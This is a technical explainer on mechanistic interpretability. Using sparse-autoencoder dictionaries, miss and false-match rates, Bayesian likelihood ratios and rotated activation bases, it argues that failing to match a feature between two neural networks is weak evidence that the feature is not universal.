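# Why failing to match a feature across neural networks is weak evidence that the feature is not universal

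## What universality claims, and how features are matched between networks

Mechanistic interpretability studies which properties of an input trained neural networks detect and what they compute from those properties. Most of its findings come from close work on a single network, so their value depends on whether other networks solve the same problems in a similar way. *Universality* is the idea that they do. Researchers test it by taking a feature found in one network and searching for a matching feature in another. Finding a match is fairly good evidence that both networks have the feature, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the second network lacks it, because the search can miss a shared feature in several ways.

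### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which output one number each. For a given input, these numbers are called the layer's activations, and together they form a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and has one such vector per token at every layer.

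A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Some neurons respond to a single property, but many respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore look for features in combinations of neurons, and usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector reaches along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points to one exception, in language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction captures.

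Directions also explain how neurons come to have several meanings. A layer of *n* neurons has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The features then share neurons and interfere with one another a little. This interference stays small as long as each feature is rare, because few features are active on any one input.

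To pull such features apart, researchers train a second, small network on the activations of the first. This *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an activation vector **x** goes through two steps, encoding and reconstruction:

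$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of dictionary entry *i*, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, a vector of length one. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model, and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 entries.

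An entry in such a dictionary is a *dictionary feature*, a part of the SAE that may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) call the learned component a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the property it may capture.

Three other tools come up repeatedly in this report. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a given property from a network's activations. *Ablation* means removing a feature, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring how the network's output changes. *Steering* means setting a feature to a high value and observing what the network produces.

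### The universality claim

Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the last of three speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which are image models with quite different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that correlation alone would not show that two features are the same, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could correlate highly and still be different features. They wrote that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if the claim held in its strongest sense, but would have to study a handful of important models one by one if it were mostly false.

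The word "analogous" can be read in different ways, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the claim. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* is the claim only that common principles govern what networks learn, while each network implements them with its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

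They tested both forms on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a finite group, as in adding hours on a clock face. Every network they examined used the same algorithm, which turned the two inputs into matrices, multiplied them, and read the answer off the product. But a group usually has several distinct sets of matrices that work, and the networks differed in which sets they used, how many, and in what order they learned them, even when only the random seed changed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

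How much an unmatched feature matters depends on which form of universality is being tested. If one of these networks uses a set of matrices that another doesn't, that is a counterexample to strong universality but not to weak universality. Chughtai and colleagues could tell that the set was really missing because they had worked out the whole algorithm and knew every feature that a network might use. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so researchers have to rely on matching. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) considers a further version of the claim, in which the final test is whether the two sets of features have the same arrangement in space up to a rotation, rather than whether individual entries match.

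### The matching procedure

As a running example, suppose that network A, a language model, has a feature for base64 text. Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as a picture in an email, as a string of letters, digits and two other characters. Suppose also that a search of network B, which was trained on the same text but started from different random weights, finds no match for this feature. The failed search is invented, but Bricken and colleagues did find a base64 feature in their small model and searched for it in a second model that differed only in its random seed. They found a match with a correlation of 0.85.

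Researchers first choose which units to compare. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared single neurons in *Convergent Learning*, which set the pattern for later work. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts, all with nearly equal accuracy (58.65 to 58.84 percent), and tested whether the copies had learned the same features. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did the same for five copies of the language model GPT-2 and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a consistent partner. Neurons are a poor choice for base64, though. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the neuron closest to the base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.18 with it, and also responded to code, HTML and parts of web addresses. Most recent work instead trains one SAE on A and another on B, then compares their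 dictionary features.

Next, every unit in A gets a similarity score with every unit in B. The commonest score is activation correlation. Researchers run both networks on the same text, record how strongly each unit responds to each token, and compute

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-\mu_i)(g_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of unit *i* in A and unit *j* in B, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. Two units that rise and fall together on the same tokens score close to 1.

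The alternative is the cosine similarity between the units' directions, $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$ for vectors of length one. It needs no text, but both directions must be in the same space, as when two SAEs describe one network. Networks that start from different random weights have no common axes, so the seventh neuron of A has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of B. Comparing their dictionaries by cosine therefore requires first fitting a map from one space to the other.

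The two scores can disagree. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two dictionary features can have identical directions and never be active together, or be active in perfect proportion and have directions at right angles, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. They add a third score, which compares how removing each feature changes the network's output. Bricken and colleagues found a milder disagreement. The activations of two features that respond to "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, had a correlation of 0.98, but the features' direct effects on the next-token scores correlated negatively. Both features strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation. They differ only in their small effects on other tokens, and these effects probably do not matter in either model.

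There are two ways to use the scores to choose a candidate match for the base64 feature. One is to take the unit in B with the highest score, even if it is already matched to another unit in A. The other is a one-to-one assignment, which uses each unit in B only once. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the assignment with the highest total score. Li and colleagues explain how a one-to-one rule can produce a bad match. If one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, the sixth filter is matched with an almost unrelated one. For SAEs, the choice of rule seems to matter little in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the sets of features matched by the two rules have an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical.

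Candidates then count as a *match* if their similarity reaches a threshold. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, require a cosine of at least 0.7 on both the encoder and the decoder side of the SAE. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also chose 0.7 after trying values from 0.5 to 0.9, and require each feature to be the other's best match. For neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) subtracts a baseline, the neuron's correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other network's layer, and calls the neuron universal if more than 0.5 is left.

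No theory sets these cutoffs, and they exclude some kinds of features more than others. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia, a transformer (the standard design for language models), with Mamba, which has a different design. The pairs that scored near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, sometimes because the paired features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. A cutoff of 0.7 will exclude many of these complex features.

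The leftover count is the number of features that remain below the threshold, including A's base64 feature. Li and colleagues described their own leftovers as features that the other network had not learned, "at least not by a single neuron". The qualification allows for a *counterpart*, which is anything in B that represents the same property, even in a form that a search over single units cannot detect. A method's miss rate is how often it overlooks a counterpart that exists, and we cannot determine it from the leftover count.

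### Three meanings of "B lacks it"

A researcher who finds no match may write that B lacks the base64 feature. This can mean that B's dictionary has no such entry, that B does not represent the property, or that B represents it but does not use it. The matching procedure directly tests only the first of these.

An SAE's dictionary leaves out many of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same small language model, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds, and only 42 percent of the entries matched. For SAEs on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Both dictionaries describe the same network, so an entry missing from one of them is not missing from the network. The unmatched entries were not merely noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner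 in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Wang and colleagues found an average best correlation of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba, 0.76 between two copies of Pythia with different seeds, and 0.81 between two SAEs on the same Pythia. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore appeared even when the network stayed the same.

For the base64 feature to be universal, B's activations must represent base64. If they don't, no combination of B's neurons separates base64 from other text. A probe can test this without a dictionary. Base64 is easy to produce (Bricken and colleagues modelled it as random draws from its 64 characters), so a researcher can feed B a mixture of base64 and ordinary text and train a classifier on the activations to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on strings it has not seen, the activations contain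 the information, whether or not the SAE found a base64 feature. However, a network's early layers still carry much of the raw input, so the probe may pick up something the network has merely passed along. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

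The last possibility is that B's activations do distinguish base64 but the rest of the network doesn't use the distinction. Ablation tests this by removing the base64 direction from B and checking whether B's predictions on base64 strings get worse. Match scores are a poor guide to the outcome. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on language models before and after pruning, which compresses a network by setting many of its weights to zero. Ablating the 100 features that matched best across the two versions affected the output about as much as ablating the 100 that matched worst. If ablation in B changes nothing, Olah and colleagues' claim about features can still be true of base64, but their claim about circuits would fail for it, because a circuit includes the connections through which later layers use a feature.

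## How much a failed match tells us

The search for A's base64 feature in network B failed either because B has no counterpart or because the search missed it. The more often the search misses counterparts that exist, the weaker the evidence that B has none, and researchers can estimate how often it misses them.

### From "no match" to "absent"

Networks A and B share a feature of A if B contains at least one counterpart of it, in any form, so one good example is enough to show that they do. If the matching procedure pairs A's base64 feature with an entry in B's dictionary that responds to the same strings, the researcher can examine that counterpart, remove it from B or test it on new text. There is no need to search for the other forms it might have taken.

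A feature is absent from network B only if B doesn't represent it in any form, but the procedure searches only the single entries of one dictionary. B may represent base64 along a direction that has no entry in the dictionary. The dictionary may split base64 between two entries, neither of which closely resembles network A's feature. Or the right entry may be there but score 0.65, below a cutoff of 0.7.

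To conclude from a failed match that B lacks the feature, a researcher must also assume that the procedure would probably have found a counterpart if B had one. This assumption is about the procedure, so the researcher can test it separately on a case where a counterpart is known to exist.

### Two error rates

Two numbers describe how a matching method goes wrong. One is its miss rate, *m*. The other is its *false match rate*, *f*, the probability that it reports a match although no counterpart exists. A *likelihood ratio* shows how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another: it divides the probability of the result under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. For the two possible results of a search,

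$$\frac{P(\text{no match}\mid\text{absent})}{P(\text{no match}\mid\text{present})}=\frac{1-f}{m}\qquad\qquad\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{absent})}=\frac{1-m}{f}$$

Multiplying the odds before the search by the ratio gives the odds after it.

The most direct way to estimate *m* is to compare a network with itself, as Paulo and Belrose did with two SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M. If every entry stands for something the network represents, the 58 percent of entries that had no match are all misses, so *m* = 0.58. The false match rate is harder to estimate because that requires features known to be absent, so we will assume *f* = 0.05 for now.

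A failed match then favours absence by 0.95/0.58, or about 1.6 to 1. A match favours presence by 0.42/0.05, or 8.4 to 1. A researcher who began with even odds would be 62 percent confident after a failed match that the feature is absent, and 89 percent confident after a match that it is present.

A failed match is weak evidence whatever we guess for *f*. Even if the method never reported a false match, the ratio could not exceed 1/*m*, which is 1.7 here. A successful match favours presence by 42 to 1 if *f* = 0.01, but by only 2.1 to 1 if *f* = 0.2.

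A better method, with *m* also at 0.05, would remove the asymmetry. Both ratios would be 19, and a failed match would take the researcher from even odds to 95 percent confidence that the feature is absent. For any method that does better than chance (*m* + *f* below 1), a match is more informative than a failed match exactly when *m* is larger than *f*. A very loose cutoff can make the failed match more informative. With *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.3, a failed match favours absence by 14 to 1, while a match favours presence by only about 3 to 1.

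The starting odds also matter. Networks that train on the same text probably share many features, so even odds may overstate the chance that a feature is absent. If the researcher starts 90 percent confident that B has a base64 feature, a failed match with *m* = 0.58 raises the probability that B lacks it from 10 to 15 percent.

### What the same-network control shows

Paulo and Belrose could match only 30 percent of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, so *m* was 0.70 and a failed match would favour absence by only 1.4 to 1.

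They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, nine in all, and found that about 35 percent of the entries appeared in only one SAE. If each new search independently had a 58 percent chance of missing a given entry, all eight would miss it only 1.3 percent of the time, so the misses are far from independent. The 58 and 35 percent figures would both result if the method missed 35 percent of the entries every time and each of the others about 35 percent of the time. Repeating the search with new seeds is therefore a weak way to confirm an absence. Eight failures would favour absence by up to 78 to 1 if they were independent, but by at most 2.9 to 1 at the observed 35 percent.

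The control's miss rate would also be too low to represent SAEs with different random seeds if its own two SAEs shared a seed. Two SAEs that start with identical dictionaries can end up with similar entries in similar places because training did not move them far apart. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, from the same seed. Another group had matched features successfully between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

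The order of the training data may have a similar effect. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, as Paulo and Belrose had done, and note that this probably made their dictionaries easier to match.

The miss rate also varies with the design of the SAE. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest activations for each token, on Pythia-70M. They trained three at each setting of *k* and called an entry stable if it had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in both of the other dictionaries. At *k* = 64, 64 percent of entries were stable; at 128, 56 percent; at 256, only 3 percent. Most entries at *k* = 256 never fired, but only about 16 percent of those that did were stable. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap with a larger *k* or a larger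 dictionary, and more with longer training.

The cutoff for counting a match matters just as much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on little data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE trained on 50 million tokens with the language model Qwen3-8B, 73 percent of entries had a match in the reference at a cutoff of 0.3, 49 percent at 0.5 and 18 percent at 0.7. For the same type on Gemma-2-2B, the share at 0.7 rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. These SAEs probably shared a starting point, because two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. If so, the miss rates between independent runs are even higher.

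Some settings produce much higher agreement between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this agreement should be a standard test of an SAE. They tuned each type of SAE for agreement and, with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired entries. About 83 percent of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so that cutoff would give a miss rate of about 0.17. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which matches entries by decoder direction alone, reports an intermediate rate, with entries reappearing in about three quarters of other runs on average.

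The table shows what each of these miss rates implies, with *f* held at 0.05. A looser cutoff probably also raises *f*, so the last row somewhat overstates how informative the match is.

| Network compared with itself | Miss rate *m* | Failed match favours absence by | Probability of absence, from even odds | Match favours presence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 0.70 | 1.4 | 58% | 6.0 |
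| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 0.58 | 1.6 | 62% | 8.4 |
| GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) | 0.25 | 3.8 | 79% | 15 |
| Pythia-160M, cutoff 0.58 (Song and colleagues) | 0.17 | 5.6 | 85% | 17 |

In theory, the miss rate could fall to almost zero. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries. Both dictionaries must reconstruct the data exactly with a fixed small number of active entries, the data must be rich enough, and no two sparse combinations of entries can give the same sum. In a synthetic test, TopK SAEs with exactly as many entries as there were true features recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

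Real dictionaries rarely have the right size. When Song and colleagues gave the SAE twice as many entries as there were true features, its entries still closely resembled true features (0.95), but two runs resembled each other less (0.77), because several entries could represent a feature well and different runs learned different ones. When they gave it a tenth as many entries as features, agreement between runs fell to 0.60. A language model almost certainly has more features than any dictionary has entries, so we should expect some failed matches of this kind.

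### How often a match is false

A match is strong evidence only if false matches are rare. Lim and colleagues tested whether chance alone could produce matches by randomly rotating one dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. When they searched again, no pair passed 0.7. They also checked whether real matches responded to the same text, and found that the activations of matched entries had a median correlation of 0.90, against 0.03 or less for the second-best candidate.

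False matches can arise by chance, but also when two entries resemble each other yet do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested for this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the model, separately removed its partner, which came from an SAE with a different seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions.

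These figures overstate the problem for a method with a cutoff, because Li matched every feature to a partner, however poor the match. A rule that predicted success only for pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong for at most 3.4 percent of pairs. It therefore seems reasonable to assume a false match rate of a few percent for a strict cutoff, but not for a loose one, especially if "counterpart" means something that plays the same role in the network.

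### Correcting a share of matches

Papers on universality often report a share: so many percent of A's features have a match in B. The same two error rates turn this observed share into an estimate of the true one. Let *T* be the true share of A's features that have a counterpart in B. The method finds a fraction 1 − *m* of those, and wrongly reports a match for a fraction *f* of the others, so the observed share *s* is

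$$s = T(1-m) + (1-T)f \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad T = \frac{s-f}{1-m-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the method matches 25 percent of A's features to features in B. With a miss rate *m* of 0.58 and a false-match rate *f* of 0.05, the estimated share of A's features that have a counterpart in B is 0.20/0.37, or about 54 percent. Of every 1,000 features in A, about 540 have a counterpart, and the method finds 227 of these and misses 313. It also reports false matches for 23 of the 460 features without a counterpart, which brings the total to the observed 250 matches. Treating the other 750 features as unique to A would be wrong for 313 of them, or roughly two in five.

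The estimate is sensitive to *m*. The same observed share of 25 percent implies a true share of 80 percent with the miss rate from Llama 3 8B, 0.70, and 29 percent with a miss rate of 0.25. When *m* = 0.58, the formula divides by 0.37, which multiplies any error in *s* by 2.7. The result can also be impossible. With the same *m*, an observed share of 50 percent would give a true share of 122 percent, which would mean that the method misses less between the two networks than it did in the control, so the control was the wrong one.

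The correction's main assumption is that misses are as common between two networks as within one. The control should at least use the same type and size of SAE, the same amount of training, the same similarity score and the same cutoff. Even then, B may represent the feature in a different form, and comparing directions between networks requires an alignment map, which adds its own errors. These difficulties make the miss rate between networks higher than the control suggests, so the corrected share will tend to be too low. The gap need not be large. In the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, most of the shortfall from a perfect score was already there between two SAEs on the same network. But if many of the dictionary entries are not features of the network at all, the control overstates *m*, and the corrected share will tend to be too high.

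### Absence of evidence is still some evidence

Failing to match a feature in network B is some evidence that B lacks it. People often defend a failed search by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but this is false if taken literally. The probability that B has the feature before the search is an average of the probabilities after a match and after a failed match, weighted by how likely each result is. If a match would raise the probability, a failed match must lower it.

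In the example with even odds, *m* = 0.58 and *f* = 0.05, the search has a 23.5 percent chance of producing a match, which would raise the probability that B has the feature from 50 to 89 percent. It has a 76.5 percent chance of producing no match, which would lower the probability by only 12 points, to 38 percent. A failed match is weak evidence because it is likely whether or not B has the feature.

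On this probabilistic account, an absence of evidence counts for much only when the researcher had good reason to expect evidence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that the account does not fit how geologists who study the distant past work. They rarely expect to find evidence, but they still appeal to its absence. Brewer argues that such appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one.

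For feature matching, the auxiliary hypotheses would include that the dictionary was large enough and that the cutoff was not too strict. A failed match is a good reason to check these, and further tests can lower the miss rate, but that does not make the failed match itself stronger evidence that the feature is absent.

### Entries that may not be features

The 0.58 figure assumes that every dictionary entry represents a feature of the network. Some entries may instead be artifacts of the SAE's random initialization. If so, the second SAE missed nothing by not reproducing them, and the true miss rate is lower.

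In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with partly random directions or activation patterns scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and about as well on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still produced entries with convincing automatic explanations, but few of these entries reappeared from one seed to the next.

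This evidence does not show that unmatched entries in general are artifacts. In the synthetic test by Song and colleagues with too many entries, both dictionaries were accurate but still disagreed. Paulo and Belrose found that entries with no partner often had clear meanings. But if half of all entries were artifacts, and artifacts matched only at the false match rate, the method would have to find 79 percent of the real features to produce an overall match rate of 42 percent, so *m* would be only 0.21. A failed match on a feature known to be real would then favour absence by 4.5 to 1.

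But the researcher who finds no match for A's base64 feature does not know that the feature is real. Suppose half of all entries are artifacts, and B is equally likely to have or lack each of the rest. After a failed match, there is then a 62 percent chance that the entry was never a feature of A, a 7 percent chance that B has the feature and the search missed it, and a 31 percent chance that A has the feature and B lacks it. Only the last is a counterexample to universality, and its probability is half the 62 percent it had in the original calculation. Universality is a claim about the features of networks, so an artifact of A's SAE has no bearing on it. The objection lowers the miss rate, but it also makes a failed match weaker evidence against universality.

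### Frequent and important features

Misses are also more common among features that fire rarely. When Song and colleagues sorted their paired entries by how often they fired, those that fired 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners in the other run. The average rose steadily with frequency, reaching 0.96 for the 33 most frequent entries. Features that reappear also contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, removing a set of entries that reappeared in nearly every run damaged both much more than removing four times as many entries that almost never reappeared.

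If A has a frequent, influential feature and a search of B finds no match, the miss rate for that feature may be far below 0.58, so the failed match is stronger evidence that the feature is not universal. But if base64 strings turn up only once or twice per million tokens, the average partner for a feature that rare would fall well short of a 0.7 cutoff even in a second SAE on the same network.

Frequency is only a rough guide to whether a particular feature will find a match, though. Paulo and Belrose found that many entries with no partner fired more often than the average entry that all nine SAEs shared. Lim and colleagues found that a randomly chosen stable entry fired more often than a randomly chosen unstable one 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

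A better predictor of whether an entry would reappear was how crowded its surroundings are, measured as the average cosine between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Entries in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had expected. Crowding alone reached 82 percent, and six such statistics together reached 87 percent, all computed from a single training run. A researcher could use them to estimate a miss rate for A's base64 feature instead of relying on the average for the whole dictionary.

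Even when a frequent feature has a low miss rate, the conclusion from a failed match depends on how likely B was to have the feature in the first place. The features that SAEs recover most reliably may also be the ones a second network is most likely to learn, because they are common in the text used to train both networks. If the researcher was 90 percent confident beforehand that B had the feature, then after a failed match there is a 68 percent chance that B lacks it, even with *m* = 0.05 and a ratio of 19 to 1.

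## The same information on rotated axes

The miss rates so far come from comparing a network with itself. Separately trained networks have no common axes, so a search that compares directions can also miss a feature for that reason. Networks A and B may each represent base64 along some direction, but the coordinates of A's direction mean nothing in B's space.

### Which layers can rotate

Rotating a network's activations need not change anything it computes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, begin with a network of two layers that only multiply by matrices. If we turn the first layer's output by a rotation *O*, the second layer can turn it back:

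$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2W_1\mathbf{x} = (W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)\mathbf{x}$$

After the rotation, the network gives the same answer to each input as it did before, but each neuron between the two layers now holds a mixture of what several neurons held. Individual neurons in such a network have no particular meaning.

Most layers also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which ties the computation to the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons hold (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), and rotating by 45 degrees then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so the next layer cannot simply undo the rotation, although it can undo a reordering of the neurons because ReLU applies the same function to each one.

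Brown and colleagues tested whether retraining could make up for a rotation. They trained a small image classifier to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then randomly rotated its first layer, froze it and retrained the others. They repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell sharply, about as much as if they had never trained the rotated layers.

A layer of neurons therefore rules out arbitrary axes, but two networks can still use different ones. When Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two separately trained networks as well as possible, the correlation between paired neurons hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones.

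In a transformer, layers pass information through the *residual stream*, a running sum that each layer adds its output to and later layers read from. The stream has no nonlinearity of its own, so if we multiply every matrix that writes to it by a rotation $O$ and every matrix that reads from it by $O^{-1}$, the network computes nearly the same function. The symmetry is not exact because the normalisation step before each layer usually treats coordinates separately.

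In theory, the axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some of them are special. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the cause, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each dimension. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if we rotate a network's parameters, train it with plain gradient descent and rotate back, we get the same network as without the rotation, whereas with Adam we get a different one.

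Favoured coordinates within one network don't help a researcher compare it with another, because nothing in Adam makes a given coordinate represent the same property in both. But when Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of the first one's frozen early layers, freezing only two blocks made neurons in the later layers correspond much better.

### Four features without a match

A small example shows what a rotation does to a matching score. Suppose that A represents four features along the four axes of a four-dimensional space, with base64 along (1, 0, 0, 0). Dictionary B uses these four directions:

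$$\mathbf{b}_1=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)\quad \mathbf{b}_2=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)\quad \mathbf{b}_3=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)\quad \mathbf{b}_4=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

B's directions have length one and lie at right angles, so they span the same space as A's. But the cosine between any of A's directions and any of B's is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature of A passes a 0.7 threshold, and a researcher would report that the two dictionaries have nothing in common. Yet the base64 direction is $\tfrac12(\mathbf{b}_1+\mathbf{b}_2+\mathbf{b}_3+\mathbf{b}_4)$, so B's space contains it.

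These numbers can arise in two ways, which call for different remedies. Network B may have the same four features as A but represent them along the **b** directions, because its whole activation space is rotated. Rotating an activation vector and a feature's direction together leaves their dot product unchanged, since $(O\mathbf{d})\cdot(O\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. B's first feature is then active exactly when A's is, so comparing activations would match them with a correlation of 1, even though the cosine between their directions is 0.5. We could also match the features by comparing how removing each one changes the network's predictions, because both networks predict the same tokens. Cosine similarity would match them only after we work out the rotation and reverse it.

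Alternatively, both networks may represent the four features along A's axes, while the SAE trained on B has learned the **b** directions. Each of B's entries responds to a mixture of all four features. If the features vary independently and equally, the activation correlation between any feature of A and any entry of B also has magnitude 0.5, ignoring the SAE's cutoff at zero. The networks' representations aren't rotated relative to each other, so reversing a rotation won't help match the features.

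An SAE usually has a reason to prefer A's axes, since it aims to describe each activation vector with few active entries and, in some designs, a small total activation. How strong the reason is depends on which features occur together:

| Activation vector | Cost on A's axes | Cost on B's axes |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 active entry, total 3 | 4 active entries, total 6 |
| (3, 3, 0, 0) | 2 active entries, total 6 | 2 active entries, total 6 |
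| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 4 active entries, total 12 | 1 active entry, total 6 |

If features appear one at a time, A's axes are clearly cheaper. If they often appear together, the two descriptions can cost the same, and the SAE's random starting point may decide between them. (A real SAE would also need the reverses of some **b** directions, because its activations cannot be negative, but the cosines would still be 0.5 in size.)

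Cosines are also higher in four dimensions than they would be in practice. In a space of *d* dimensions, the highest cosine between a given direction and *N* random ones is typically at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$, which is 0.18 for 512 dimensions and a dictionary of 4,096 entries. If B's space is a random rotation of A's, a search by raw cosine with a cutoff of 0.7 will therefore miss essentially every shared feature. Because the miss rate is close to 1, the likelihood ratio of a failed match is also close to 1, so a failed match gives almost no information about whether the feature is absent.

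### Shared subspaces in image classifiers

Early experiments on neurons gave evidence that networks can share a subspace but differ in their axes. Li and colleagues searched a second copy of their classifier for each neuron's best partner. In the first layer, 17 percent of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37 percent in the second layer, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth.

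Li and colleagues then stopped requiring each neuron to match a single partner. They fitted a linear map that predicted each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In the first two layers, this sparse map predicted about as well as one fitted without the penalty. The sparse maps they chose used an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each neuron in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. When they clustered the weights in the first layer, they found groups of four neurons in each network that appeared to span the same four-dimensional subspace, much as in the example above. They concluded that the networks learn common subspaces but not the same basis vectors.

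Their evidence for this stops at the second layer. In the third to fifth layers, the map performed poorly even without the penalty, and they could not say why. The networks might differ there, or the fitting might have failed. Most neurons in these layers also lacked a partner, so the rotation account is supported only in the layers with fewer unmatched neurons to explain.

### Similar arrangements of features

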